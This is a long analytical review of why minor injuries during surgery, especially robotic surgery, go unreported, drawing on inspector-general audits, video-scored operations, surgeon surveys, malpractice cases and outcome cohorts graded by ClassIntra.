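The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) ran the largest test of hospital incident systems. It had earlier reviewed the care of a national sample of hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and identified the events that harmed them. It then asked the hospitals whether they had recorded those events and published the results in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*.

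Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) describes a sample of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and had 299 harm events among them. In 2023, 154 hospitals returned surveys about 266 of the events. The hospitals had not captured 49% of these in an incident reporting system or any other surveillance system, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%.

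The headline that hospitals missed half of all harm is therefore the best case for them. A companion report, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, lists 94 events that hospitals had definitely captured, about 35% of the 266. The true capture rate is between 35% and 51%, depending on how many of the unclear cases hospitals captured.

According to the companion report, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body. The hospitals had reported only five of those 15, even though they already knew about the harm.

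TechTarget presents the 2025 result as an improvement, because the same office found in 2012 that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events. Some of the difference may come from a change in what was counted. The 2012 report, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, says that incident reporting systems captured 14% of events. The newer figure also counts events that hospitals found through other kinds of surveillance. A hospital that detects infections from laboratory results, for instance, could capture more harm without its staff filing more incident reports.

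These capture rates cover every kind of harm in hospital, from drug reactions to pressure sores. OR Manager's *Nearly half of hospital patient harm events go unreported, OIG reveals* (2025) says that surgical events in particular went unrecorded. The capture rate for minor unintended damage is probably lower than the overall rate. Staff often told the inspector general that they had not thought of an event as harm, and a tear that heals after one stitch is easier to dismiss than most events in the sample.

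Studies limited to surgical departments also suggest under-reporting, although they lack a full count of adverse events. *Frequency and content analysis of adverse event reports in surgical centers* examined 163 reports from the surgical centres of eight hospitals between January 2019 and March 2023. If those were all the reports, each hospital filed about one every two and a half months. Burns and organ damage were among the most common subjects, so staff do sometimes report the kinds of injury that surgical instruments cause. But eight surgical centres must have performed many thousands of operations in four years, and if even one in a hundred involved a small injury, most of those injuries went unreported.

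Near misses are reported even less often. Mattioli, Guida and Montobbio (2012), in *Near-miss events are really missed!*, analysed a voluntary reporting system in a department of paediatric surgery and found that staff had officially reported very few. The gap between events and reports is narrower for complications, which last longer and are harder to overlook. *Appraisal of Intraoperative Adverse Events to Improve Postoperative Care* cites a study in which a review of patients' charts found twice as many complications during and after surgery as the treating teams had reported.

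### Robotic operations scored from video

Researchers have begun to apply human reliability analysis to robotic surgery. In *Association of skill and errors with outcomes in robotic rectal cancer surgery*, Boal, Reali and colleagues (2025) recorded 30 robotic operations in the UK to remove part or all of the rectum and the fatty tissue around it. The seven senior surgeons had previously done a median of 300 robotic operations. Blinded reviewers needed 181 hours to annotate 110.5 hours of video, which helps to explain why such studies are small.

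The reviewers logged 1,540 errors. In about two-thirds, instruments clashed or the surgeon held a needle out of view. The researchers analysed these separately because they rarely had consequences. The other 538 errors, a median of 13 per operation, included 279 near misses, 256 errors with minor consequences and three with major ones. The typical operation had seven errors with minor consequences.

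Most of these consequences were very small. The reviewers most often coded the consequence as a slow ooze of blood (201 of 545 coded errors), followed by a risk of injury to another structure (165). Errors actually injured another structure 18 times and the pelvic nerves 15 times. The monopolar scissors were involved in almost half of the errors and blunt graspers in 30%. In 32 cases the error was that an instrument was out of view.

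The list also includes one blunt injury to the bowel and one electrical burn to an internal organ. One burn in 30 operations is far too few to establish a rate. But even if such burns were a hundred times rarer, at one in 3,000, the 570,000 da Vinci operations performed worldwide in 2014 would have produced about 190 that year. The FDA's data on soft-tissue robots since 2021 contain 28 reports with the code for a bowel burn. This comparison suggests that the database contains a very small share of the burns that happen. It does not show that companies broke the rules, because many of the missing burns would not have met the legal threshold for a device report, and some would have affected organs other than the bowel.

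Boal and colleagues did not check whether the surgeons had mentioned these errors in operative or incident reports, so their study does not show what share was reported. The nearest available comparison is with Pennsylvania, where hospitals filed roughly one report of any kind per hundred robotic operations. Most oozing would not count as an incident under that state's law. But even if only one in fifty of the minor consequential errors counted, there would be about 17 incidents per hundred operations.

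Video counts depend heavily on who is watching. Two trained reviewers agreed on a median of only 35% of the errors in the same videos before Boal and colleagues held sessions to align the reviewers' standards, and on 90% afterwards. They often disagreed because one of them had missed an error. The hardest disagreements were about the threshold for counting something as an error. For example, when a surgeon pulls tissue to exactly the right tension and it bleeds a little, one reviewer may record a minor error and another good technique.

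Reviewers without that preparation vary even more. In *Surgical experience and identification of errors in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, ten surgeons who were new to annotating video reported 907 errors in a set of gallbladder operations. Two surgeons accounted for about 40% of the errors, and the researchers concluded that these two had over-reported. Reviewers agree more easily on injuries than on errors. Bonrath and colleagues' two reviewers described the 66 events almost identically and needed to discuss only one, which one reviewer had called a bruise and the other a tear.

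The differences between studies are therefore partly differences in what the reviewers were looking for.

| Study | Operations | What the reviewers counted | Average per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonrath and colleagues | 54 laparoscopic gastric bypasses | Injuries and other minor events | 1.2 |
| Curtis and colleagues | 175 laparoscopic rectal operations | Errors, including near misses | 6.4 |
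| Jung and colleagues | 132 laparoscopic general operations | Errors, including harmless ones | 26 |
| Nensi and colleagues | 25 laparoscopic hysterectomies | Adverse events | 0.1 |
| Rai and colleagues | 80 minimally invasive urological operations | Clinically significant adverse events | 1.7 |
| Boal and colleagues | 30 robotic rectal operations | Errors, without clashes and needles out of view | 17.9 |

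Reviewers counted almost three times as many errors in the robotic rectal operations as in the laparoscopic ones, but this is not evidence that robots are more dangerous. Different reviewers scored the two kinds of operation, and Boal and colleagues' reviewers learned in calibration sessions to notice errors they had at first overlooked. A fair comparison would need the same reviewers to score both kinds without knowing what each surgeon had reported.

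Other studies of robotic surgery have counted different things. In *The application of objective clinical human reliability analysis (OCHRA)*, Gorard, Boal and colleagues (2023) scored beginners on a simulator and in a practice laboratory, where there is no patient to injure. In *Miscommunication associated with flow disruptions in the robotic operating room*, Simonson, Corpin and Steele (2025) placed observers in 75 robotic operations to study failures of communication, which can occur up to three times an hour. The observers could also have noted injuries and later looked for them in the hospital's records, but that was not the purpose of the study.

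One robotic study combines video with a standard scale for injuries. *Intraoperative Adverse Events in Robot-Assisted Minimally Invasive Esophagectomy (RAMIE)* used ClassIntra to grade events during robotic removal of the oesophagus at an expert centre that routinely records its operations. Minor events may still have been under-reported, according to the paper, because small deviations pass quickly and the surgeon resolves them before anyone writes them down. Stored video helps only if someone watches all of it for small injuries.

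A robot's log can also be a fuller record, at least of supplies. In *Capturing and Improving Case Charge Accuracy in Robotic Surgery Programs*, a hospital compared the robotic items its staff had entered in the medical record with those the robot had logged. The two disagreed in 60% of operations. Hospitals have a financial reason to record these items correctly because they charge for them, whereas nobody loses money when a nurse or surgeon leaves out a small tear.

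## Why surgeons say they do not report

Surgeons usually notice the small injuries they cause in view of the camera, and they describe many of them in their operative reports, but far fewer are recorded in a form that a hospital could count. Researchers have asked surgeons why in surveys and interviews, and court records show what patients complain about when they sue over robotic surgery. The surveys cover surgery in general, and none reports separate results for robotic operations.

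### What surgeons told researchers

Han, Bohnen and colleagues (2017), in *The Surgeon as the Second Victim?*, sent a 29-question survey to every surgeon at three Boston teaching hospitals of the same university, and 126 (44.8%) responded. Half of the respondents named fear of litigation as a barrier to reporting intraoperative adverse events, 49% named the lack of a standard reporting system, and 48% named the lack of a clear definition. The first and third answers differ by only two or three surgeons, so the survey does not show that fear of litigation is the main barrier.

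A "second victim" is a health worker who suffers psychologically after an event that harmed a patient. In the Boston survey, 84% of surgeons reported such a reaction, most often anxiety (66%), guilt (60%) and sadness (52%), and 42% felt shame or embarrassment. About a quarter (26%) preferred not to see their own rate of adverse events.

In *Intraoperative adverse events among surgeons in Singapore*, Yaow, Ng and colleagues (2024) surveyed 341 surgeons at four hospitals and received 196 replies (57.5%). They defined an adverse event as any inadvertent injury during an operation, which is close to the subject of this report. Of the 135 surgeons who said they had dealt with one, 74 had reported all such events to the hospital, 19 some and 42 none. When asked what made them more likely to report, 48% of all respondents chose a poor outcome for the patient, 44% severity and 39% the risk of litigation.

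*Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* (Anderson, Stephens and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller survey of general surgeons and urologists at the University of Kentucky. Of the 116 people surveyed, 39 replied (34%), including 15 surgeons in training. Two-thirds felt that an incident report "writes up" the person instead of the problem, and 64% said they heard too little about changes made afterwards. Of the 37 who said whether they had filed a report in the past year, only 13 had.

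Cacciamani, Sholklapper and colleagues planned to study similar questions worldwide in a much larger project, ICARUS. *Study Protocol for the Intraoperative Complications Assessment and Reporting with Universal Standards* describes three planned surveys of surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and other specialists. One covers experience of adverse events and barriers to reporting them, another is meant to produce agreed definitions, and the third tests whether people grade the same event alike on five existing scales. The team emailed 86,574 people, most of whom had published in leading journals, and encouraged them to pass the invitation on.

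No results on barriers appear to have been published by early December 2026. When they are, the sample may be less representative than its size suggests. The team calculated that it needed 2,398 replies for a margin of error of 2 percentage points, which is fewer than 3% of those invited. But that margin assumes a random sample, and researchers who volunteer for a survey on adverse events are probably more interested in the subject than most surgeons.

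### Six explanations and their predictions

The surveys and the earlier comparisons of records suggest five explanations for unreported injuries, and robotic surgery adds a sixth. All six can apply to the same surgeon, but they predict different patterns of under-reporting.

| Why the surgeon did not report | What we should then find |
|---|---|
| Did not notice the damage | The injury is missing from the operative report as well as from every form |
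| Judged it a normal part of operating | The injury is in the operative report but not on forms, and surgeons report small injuries least |
| Had no category for it | A clear definition and a suitable form close most of the gap |
| Found reporting slow and useless | Quick forms and feedback raise reporting |
| Feared a lawsuit or loss of reputation | Surgeons avoid questions after an injury and keep it out of records that a court can obtain |
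| Could not tell whether the machine, its maker or the surgeon was at fault | Surgeons report obvious device faults but not ambiguous injuries, and report less in robotic surgery than in laparoscopy |

### Damage the surgeon did not notice

Surgeons cannot report injuries they do not know about. Robotic surgery makes injuries easier to miss because the view is narrow, most robots give little sense of touch, and stray current can burn tissue that nobody is watching. Some of the worst outcomes in court cases began with an undetected injury. Keenan and colleagues list a robotic hysterectomy in which nobody detected a hole in the bowel and the patient died of sepsis.

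But this explanation does not account for most of the gap researchers have measured. Peponis and colleagues found most of their unreported events by reading the surgeons' own operative reports, so those surgeons knew about the injuries. In the gastric bypass videos Bonrath and colleagues reviewed, the operating team had recognized every event during the operation.

Neither study could count injuries that nobody saw. Surveys miss them too, because surgeons cannot explain why they left out a burn they never noticed. The evidence therefore shows that surgeons fail to report many injuries they know about, but it gives little indication of how many they never see.

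### Damage that seems normal

Operating means cutting and pulling tissue, and some of it will tear. A surgeon who frees the bowel from dense scar tissue expects to make a few shallow tears and to stitch the deeper ones, and sees the repair as part of the operation. If surgeons reported every such event, hospitals would also struggle to find the important reports. The typical robotic rectal operation that Boal and colleagues scored had seven errors with minor consequences, mostly slight bleeding.

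Surgeons told Peponis and colleagues about the mildest injuries least often, which fits this explanation well. In Kentucky, 59% said they typically report only significant adverse events. *Beyond the report*, a 2026 study of maternity care based on 14 interviews and 400 incident reports, similarly found that staff often left out haemorrhages and near misses when the outcome was good.

Surgeons also seem to recall fewer events than their caseloads would predict. In the Boston survey, 83% of surgeons performed more than 150 procedures a year. Peponis and colleagues found events in 7.5% of operations according to surgeons' answers and in 21% according to their operative reports. At those rates, a surgeon who does 150 operations a year would have between 11 and 31 events. Yet only 9% of the Boston surgeons recalled more than six in the past year, and about a fifth recalled none.

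Some of those surgeons work in specialties with fewer such injuries, and some may have preferred not to admit to more. But in Singapore, too, 61 of 196 surgeons said they had never dealt with an inadvertent injury during an operation, although the respondents averaged 14 years' experience. Many of those 61 had probably caused small injuries that they did not think of as adverse events.

Surgeons' idea of what is normal cannot explain all under-reporting. Peponis and colleagues found that almost half of the most serious injuries also went unreported, and few surgeons would consider an injury routine if it made them abandon an operation.

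### Damage without a category

Even a surgeon who wants to report a stitched tear may not know what to call it. In *Adverse Events in the Operating Room*, Jung, Elfassy and colleagues (2019) reviewed 47 studies of intraoperative adverse events and found 16 terms and 22 definitions. If specialist researchers cannot agree, a surgeon can hardly be expected to know whether a stitched tear should be reported. European surgeons surveyed during the development of the EAES scale also named the lack of an accepted system as the main barrier to routine reporting.

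Hospitals provide little training in incident reporting. In *Understanding Engagement With Incident Reporting Systems Among NHS Healthcare Professionals*, fewer than one in five respondents had received formal training, and doctors seemed to use reporting systems less than nurses did.

Peponis and colleagues came close to testing whether the missing definition is the main problem, because they gave surgeons a definition and a form straight after each operation. The surgeons still reported far fewer events than they described in their own notes. However, the definition of an adverse event was general, and a surgeon could read it and still not think of a shallow tear. This is less likely with ClassIntra, whose examples include such a tear, but no one has tested whether surgeons who use it report more small injuries.

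The ICARUS team has tried to standardize how research papers report complications during surgery. *The Intraoperative Complications Assessment and Reporting with Universal Standards (ICARUS) Global Surgical* (Cacciamani, Sholklapper and colleagues, 2022) drew nine criteria from earlier reviews and two from existing grading scales. A panel of 35 surgeons added two more in the first round of a Delphi survey, a method in which experts rate proposals over several rounds until they agree. In the second round, all 13 criteria passed the 70% agreement threshold, with support ranging from 74% to 100%.

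Few journals ask for anything similar. According to the ICARUS protocol, about half of surgery and anaesthesia journals give authors guidance on adverse events around the time of surgery, but fewer than 0.5% recommend how to report those that happen during the operation. The criteria could make published studies easier to compare, but they are guidelines for authors and do not give surgeons a simple way to record a stitched tear in the operating room.

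### Reports that seem slow and useless

Filing an incident report takes time that a surgeon could spend on the next patient. The surgeon already knows what happened, has repaired the damage and has described it in the operative report. If nobody replies to incident reports and nothing changes, a surgeon with nothing to hide may reasonably stop filing them.

The Kentucky answers support part of this. Most respondents complained about the lack of feedback, but 72% believed that supervisors act on safety concerns. They were apparently more confident that someone would act on a report than that they would hear the outcome.

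Surgeons who had already opened Peponis and colleagues' form often said that no event had occurred, and the effort of reporting does not explain this. That effort probably matters more for ordinary incident reports.

### Fear of lawsuits and of colleagues

A surgeon who reports a small tear gains nothing personally and creates another document about a mistake. Legal privilege may protect that document, but courts differ on how far it extends, and few surgeons could be sure whether a particular form is protected. The professional risk is more immediate. One surgeon in Singapore described doctors being "blamed and humiliated" in front of the whole department at morbidity and mortality meetings. In Kentucky, 9 of the 15 trainees disagreed that staff feel comfortable speaking up when someone senior does something unsafe, so an assistant who saw the tear may not report it either.

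Fear is common in other fields as well. In *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, 59% of 211 staff worried about legal action, while about a third said that the form took too long and about a third that they never got feedback. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* counted 748 mentions of barriers in 110 articles. Fear of adverse consequences was the most frequent barrier, with 161 mentions, but only 30 of those concerned litigation. Others concerned blame, judgement by colleagues, and damage to careers. These counts suggest that people fear more than lawsuits, though they do not measure how strongly each fear affects behaviour.

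Fear of lawsuits does not explain surgeons' behavior well. Surgeons answered Peponis and colleagues about equally often whether or not the operative report contained an event. This result alone doesn't settle the matter, because a surgeon who feared a lawsuit could still have answered and denied the event. But according to the published figures, in about 210 operations surgeons described an event in the operative report, where a patient's lawyer could easily find it, and did not tell the researchers about it.

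However, a surgeon who fears a lawsuit may record an injury in the operative report and nowhere else, because leaving it out would look like concealment if the injury came to light later. The Singapore result is consistent with this, since 39% of surgeons said that a high risk of litigation made them more likely to report. But they were asked only what made them more likely to report, so those deterred by the risk of litigation could not say so.

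Fear of losing reputation explains surgeons' silence about minor damage better than fear of lawsuits does. A repaired tear is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, but reporting it can embarrass the surgeon in front of colleagues who would otherwise never hear of it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### What patients sue over

The main study of US lawsuits over robotic surgery, which Keenan and colleagues summarize, found 61 malpractice cases from 2006 to 2021 in the legal database Westlaw. Patients alleged negligent surgery in 82.2% of cases, a missed or wrong diagnosis in 46.7%, delayed treatment in 35.6% and lack of informed consent in 31.1%. Hysterectomy was the most common operation, at 42.2%. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases if the total is 45, but not if it is 61, so they probably cover only 2014 to 2021. Defendants won 77.8% of the verdicts in that period.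 Awards and settlements averaged about $1.25 million.

Many of these claims concern what happened after the injury. Keenan and colleagues note that the allegations of missed diagnosis were mostly about care around the operation, not the procedure itself. In one of their selected cases, a patient died after staff missed a bowel leak. The award was $1.2 million, with 40% of the fault assigned to the surgeon, 40% to a staffing agency and 20% to the hospital. In another, the surgeon perforated the bowel in two places and repaired only one, and the case ended in a verdict of $504,966 in 2025.

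None of the listed cases clearly involves a small injury that the surgeon repaired and from which the patient recovered normally, though the severity of one liver cut is not stated. One would expect this, because a patient who went home on time has little harm to claim for, and a US lawyer paid a share of the damages has little reason to take the case.

Lawsuits are also rare compared with operations. *Digital health technology-specific risks for medical malpractice liability* describes a search of another database, Bloomberg Law, that found 123 malpractice claims over robotic surgery between 2000 and 2017. US surgeons had already performed about 1,745,000 robotic operations by the end of 2013, so the search found fewer than one claim per 14,000 operations. The true rate is higher because legal databases miss many claims that the parties settle privately.

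The risk of legal action looks different over a whole career. Fifteen surgeons in the Singapore survey, or about one in nine of those who had dealt with an adverse event, had faced legal action. Patients also sometimes complain without being harmed. In *Surgeons' Experiences After Surgical Errors*, Sepehran, Amjadi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 urologists and trainees at one university in Iran. One had been summoned to court over a patient who was not harmed.

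The claims that patients bring therefore do not justify a fear of litigation over damage that stays minor. The fear is more reasonable when the damage might get worse, because a surgeon who stitches a burn cannot be sure that the bowel won't leak four days later. But failing to report the burn is a poor defence, because several of the costly cases depended on a perforation or leak that the staff found too late. The next doctor could use a record of the burn to see where to look.

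### Machine, maker or surgeon

When a hand-held grasper tears the bowel, the surgeon usually knows who moved it. With a robot, the surgeon may suspect that an arm moved by itself or that insulation failed, and have no way to check. Blaming the device in a report could prompt an investigation that finds the surgeon at fault, but accepting the blame could excuse a faulty instrument. The surgeon can avoid both problems by not reporting the damage, especially if the patient is well.

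Some evidence for this reluctance comes from outside robotic surgery. *Analysis of health care professionals' incident reports on medical devices in Croatia* cites research in which staff held back reports for fear of revealing a user error, and other research in which they usually did not report problems that could be fixed, such as a cracked scissors cover that the assistant replaces in a minute. Damaged equipment and the decision to keep using it can also both contribute to an injury. One of the Iranian urologists continued operating with a damaged endoscope lens, saw poorly and injured the patient's ureter.

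A well-known US case shows how the parties can blame each other. In September 2008 a surgeon in Washington State, Scott Bildsten, removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot. Bildsten had done two robotic prostate removals under supervision, and this was his first without it. Intuitive Surgical advised against such procedures on patients who had a body mass index of 30 or more or had previously had lower abdominal surgery. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three lower abdominal operations. Bildsten noticed a tear in the rectum and converted to open surgery, and a colleague repaired the tear. Taylor was left incontinent and unable to walk unaided, and he died about four years later.

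The surgeon, his practice and the hospital settled before trial, which left the company as the only defendant. A urologist testifying for the company told the jury that the surgeon had been negligent, and the jury found for the company. The state's Supreme Court overturned that verdict and sent the case back for a new trial. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, Justice Owens (2017) held for the court that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon, because the hospital had bought the robot and decided who was qualified to use it.

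The injury in *Taylor* was serious, and nobody disputed that it had happened. The parties argued about training, the choice of patient and the company's warnings. But a surgeon who follows such cases could reasonably conclude that the manufacturer will not support them if a device report leads to a dispute.

Courts rarely face this question; only two of the 123 claims in the Bloomberg Law search cited device failure. Device reports better fit the idea that uncertainty over blame lowers reporting in robotic surgery, since the FDA receives many reports of broken cables but is not told about most tears from working graspers. But the reporting rules would produce the same pattern even if surgeons were not reluctant to report. The clearest test would be to compare the share of small injuries that surgeons report after robotic and laparoscopic operations. No such comparison seems to exist, so the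 idea is still a plausible guess.

### Attempts to raise reporting

If surgeons leave injuries out for the reasons they give, removing those reasons should produce more reports. No randomized trial appears to have tested this among surgeons. The available studies mostly compare reporting before and after a change, and they come from other groups of doctors.

The best evidence is for feedback. Anderson and colleagues describe a controlled before-and-after study by Ngo and colleagues (2022), in which a physician replied to every doctor's report within a week and explained what had been done. Doctors' share of incident reports doubled. A share can also rise because other staff report less, but the comparison group makes this study stronger than most. Anderson and colleagues also cite a study by Krouss and colleagues in which 73 trainees went from one report a month between them to ten, which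 is still only about one report per trainee every seven months.

A form designed for one department may help too. *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors* describes an emergency department whose doctors reported 81 incidents in 2009 and 561 in 2012, after the department introduced its own system. For comparison, doctors in the whole 800-bed hospital filed about 1,000 reports a year in the central system. The new form was part of a wider quality programme, so it may not explain the whole increase.

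The closest evidence on using a prompt at the end of the operation is again the study by Peponis and colleagues. Their prompt picked up 19% of the operations that had an event in the operative report. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much better this was than the hospital's usual system. The result suggests that a prompt with a general definition will still miss most small injuries.

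Many clinicians support confidential reporting, but few studies have tested it. In *The role of communication in the operating theatre*, 99% of anaesthesia trainees agreed that a confidential system for documenting errors is important for safety, but only 36% agreed that their leaders encourage them to report incidents. Hsiao and Kopar (2025), in *Surgeon perception and attitude towards the moral imperative of institutionally addressing second-victim*, concluded from a study of surgeons and trainees that discussions of adverse events must stay confidential and inadmissible in court. These are opinions about what would help. Much of that protection already exists in the United States, and surgeons still report few small injuries.

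All of these studies counted reports, not the share of events that staff reported. A department could double its reports and still leave nearly all its minor unintended damage unreported, if the extra reports concern delays or missing equipment. To find out whether a remedy works for small injuries, researchers would need to introduce it in some operating rooms and not others, and check the reports from both against video of the operations.

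### How far to trust the stated reasons

Many surgeons did not answer the surveys, and they may differ from those who did. In Boston about 281 surgeons received the questionnaire, and roughly 63 named fear of litigation. If none of the non-respondents shared that fear, the true figure would be 22%, and if all of them did, it would be 78%. Neither extreme is likely, but the 50% found among respondents is an uncertain estimate for the whole group.

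The reasons doctors give also depend on whether they have reported before. *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents’ experience with and barriers to incident reporting* compared trainee doctors who had filed a report with those who had not. Those who had filed a report were more likely to complain about the time it took and the lack of feedback. The others were less familiar with the system and more likely to find the thought of reporting mentally burdensome. Shortening the form would address the first group's complaint about time but would do little for doctors who have never filed a report.

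Surgeons can blame lawsuits or a bad reporting form without embarrassment, since both are other people's fault, but it is harder to admit that they forgot or didn't want their colleagues to know. A surgeon who never thought of a shallow tear as an adverse event has no reason to give for not reporting it.

The questions were also about adverse events in general, and people asked about those tend to remember the serious ones. More than half of the Singapore surgeons who had dealt with an event said they had reported every one to the hospital. That is hard to reconcile with the 19% that Peponis and colleagues' prompt picked up, unless the Singapore surgeons were thinking mainly of serious injuries or remembered reporting more often than they did. Their reasons for reporting a torn artery may have little to do with their reasons for not reporting a tear they stitched. Researchers could learn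 more by finding a small injury on a recording and asking the surgeon about it within a few days.

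## Whether minor injuries matter for patients

Surgeons who don't report a small injury to the hospital's reporting system often believe it made no difference to the patient because they repaired it at once. Cohort studies can test this belief by comparing how patients with and without minor injuries fare after surgery. Even if an injury was harmless, reporting it can reveal a hazard before someone is badly hurt.

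### How outcomes change with grade

Dell-Kuster and colleagues tested ClassIntra on 2,520 patients at 18 hospitals in 12 countries. The patients had many kinds of surgery, not specifically robotic. After each operation, ward staff checked for complications daily until the patient went home, and graded them on the Clavien-Dindo scale, which runs from a small departure from normal recovery (I) to death (V).

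The teams recorded at least one event in 610 patients (24%). Of these patients, 48% had a complication, compared with 28% of those without an event, and their median stay after surgery was six days rather than three. But patients with events were already sicker and had more complex operations. The researchers therefore adjusted for age, general health, wound contamination, the team's experience, and the complexity, urgency and length of the operation.

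The table gives adjusted odds ratios for a more severe complication, compared with patients who had no event. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval, in brackets, is roughly the range of values that fit the data.

| Worst event during surgery | All patients (2,520) | Abdominal surgery only (1,270) |
|---|---|---|
| Grade I | 0.99 (0.69–1.42) | 1.10 (0.73–1.66) |
| Grade II | 1.39 (0.97–2.00) | 1.69 (1.10–2.60) |
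| Grade III | 2.62 (1.31–5.26) | 2.31 (1.21–4.41) |
| Grade IV | 3.81 (1.19–12.2) | 2.35 (0.69–8.06) |

Patients with a grade I event did no worse than patients with none, although the data don't rule out odds up to 42% higher. The effect of grade II events is less clear. If the estimated ratio of 1.39 is correct, it would raise a 28% risk of complications to about 36%, but the interval just includes no difference.

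The abdominal figures come from *Classification of intraoperative adverse events in visceral surgery* (Gawria, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2022). In that study, grade II events were linked to worse outcomes even after adjustment. Its patients are half of the original cohort, so the result isn't independent confirmation, but it is more relevant to a bowel tear than an average that includes heart and spine surgery.

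Even so, few grade II events were stitched tears. *Appraisal of Intraoperative Adverse Events to Improve Postoperative Care* reports that only 57 of the 417 grade II events in the full cohort were organ injuries. Another 172, such as drops in blood pressure that needed a drug, began with the anaesthetic or the patient's general condition. The higher risk after grade II events could come largely from problems like these. Adding an event's origin to its grade did not improve the prediction of complications, but the researchers put all surgical events in one group, so this test could not isolate tears.

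*Association of the classification of intraoperative adverse events (ClassIntra) with complications* (Drexler, Ricklefs and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from a separate cohort of 422 brain, spine and nerve operations in Hamburg. On a complication index from 0 to 100, patients without an event averaged 6.4 and those with a grade I event averaged 9.2, before any adjustment. Patients with events of grade II or above had more complications and longer hospital stays, but 29 of those 73 patients had a grade III or IV event, so the result is weak evidence about grade II events alone.

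### Robotic operations

*Intraoperative Adverse Events in Robot-Assisted Minimally Invasive Esophagectomy (RAMIE)* covers 478 robotic operations in Utrecht between 2018 and 2025. The teams recorded 46 surgical events in 41 patients. Major complications were about as common in the 20 patients with an event of grade III or above (35.0%) as in patients with no event (37.3%).

The paper does not compare patients with minor events separately, but their outcomes can be calculated from its data. Of the 21 patients with only grade I or II events, nine (43%) had a major complication and two (10%) died in hospital. Among patients with no event, 2.7% died. With 21 patients, the differences in complications and deaths could both be due to chance.

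The individual cases are more informative. Both deaths followed an injury to the thoracic duct, a vessel that carries fatty fluid through the chest. In both cases, the surgeons noticed and closed the leak during the operation and did not consider it the direct cause of death. But they held a third such leak directly responsible for a life-threatening complication, although they had graded it II and repaired it during the operation. In another case, which closely matches the bowel-tear example, the surgeon tore the outer layer of the colon and stitched it. The patient later needed a further procedure for a complication, which the surgeons did not attribute to the tear.

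The teams probably missed many of the mildest injuries, as noted in the paper. Only three of the 46 events were grade I. In the ClassIntra cohort, teams recorded about one grade I surgical event for every 2.7 more severe ones. At that ratio, the Utrecht teams would have recorded about 16 grade I events. Reviewers watched video only of operations in which the team had already registered an event.

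An injury that nobody notices during surgery can lead to another operation. In *Comparison of Laparoscopic and Robotic Intraoperative Adverse Events in Benign Gynecological Procedures*, a small study in Hyderabad, Sinha, Rupa and colleagues (2025) followed 40 robotic and 40 laparoscopic operations by one surgeon. They recorded three intraoperative adverse events in the laparoscopic group and none in the robotic group. Yet one robotic patient developed fever and abdominal pain, and on the eighth day she needed open surgery to repair her colon. The researchers suspect that an electrical instrument burned it outside the surgeon's view.

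Their analysis counts that operation as one without an event. They concluded that more severe events are associated with more severe complications, but this rests on three patients, and both patients who needed another operation were in the group with no recorded event. The *Bologna guidelines for diagnosis and management of adhesive small bowel obstruction (ASBO)* put bowel injuries that surgeons discover late in a separate category, which a grade assigned at the end of the operation cannot do.

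Some series look more reassuring. In *Intra-operative and post-operative complications of endometriosis excision using the SOSURE approach*, one surgeon recorded 17 events in 1,116 operations. All were grade II, eight were bowel injuries, and every patient recovered uneventfully. This is good evidence that prompt repair usually works, though with only 17 patients, the true rate of later complications could be as high as about one in six. The surgeon recorded no grade I events in eight years, so the series cannot show what happens after a scrape that needs no repair.

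### Difficult operations and selective records

Dense scar tissue makes a bowel tear more likely. It also makes the operation longer and the recovery harder, so patients with tears can do worse even if the tears did no harm. This confounding affects every cohort that compares patients with and without tears.

In *Adverse events during radical prostatectomy and their association with recurrence and death*, Erestam, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed forms that surgeons in Sweden had filled in straight after removing the prostates of 3,444 men, 2,610 of them with a robot. Over 12 years, cancer returned more often in men whose surgeons had recorded an adverse event. In the robotic group, recurrence was linked to heavy bleeding (hazard ratio 1.50) and difficult dissection (1.41). It was not linked to cutting a stitch in the new join between bladder and urethra (0.99), or to a mixed category that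 included repairing another organ (0.47, confidence interval 0.12 to 1.87).

That pattern suggests the difficulty of the operation mattered more than the individual mishap, and the researchers treat heavy bleeding as a sign of difficulty. But the last interval is too wide to show that damage to another organ is harmless.

The strongest evidence that minor events matter comes from *The clinical significance of intraoperative adverse events in laparoscopic radical hysterectomies* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese study of 195 laparoscopic hysterectomies for cervical cancer, none of them robotic. Two reviewers watched the unedited videos, so the count did not depend on what the surgeon chose to record. They found events in 48 patients, 39 of whom had only minor ones (grade II or lower). Complications followed in 22 of the 48 patients (45.8%), but in only six of the other 147 (4.1%).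 At least 13 of the 39 patients with only minor events must have had complications, even if all nine with a major event did. A year later, patients with events also rated their quality of life slightly lower, at 74.8 against 79.4.

Confounding is a serious concern here too, because patients with events had larger tumours and the reviewers gave their operations lower scores for technical skill. The link remained after adjustment for both, but the adjusted ratio of about 15 is so large that other differences between the groups probably contributed. Many of the injuries were also unlike a scrape on the bowel, since 44 of the 48 patients had a damaged blood vessel and at least seven patients with only minor events needed a transfusion.

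Adjustment can also bias the estimate of harm in either direction. Dell-Kuster and colleagues graded complexity by the type of operation, which cannot capture how much scar tissue a particular patient had. This could make events look more harmful than they are. They also adjusted for the length of the operation, which could hide some of the harm because an injury can itself make an operation longer. *Reporting and Grading of Complications in Urological Surgery* points to another possible bias, because the staff who assessed complications could know what had happened in the operating room. They did not know the ClassIntra grade, but they may have watched a patient with a known injury more closely.

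*Detection and potential consequences of intraoperative adverse events* (2017), a pilot study in US veterans' hospitals, found 0.7 events per operation in charts and 0.07 in staff reports. Because staff reports are incomplete, a cohort built on them would put most patients with events in the "no event" group.

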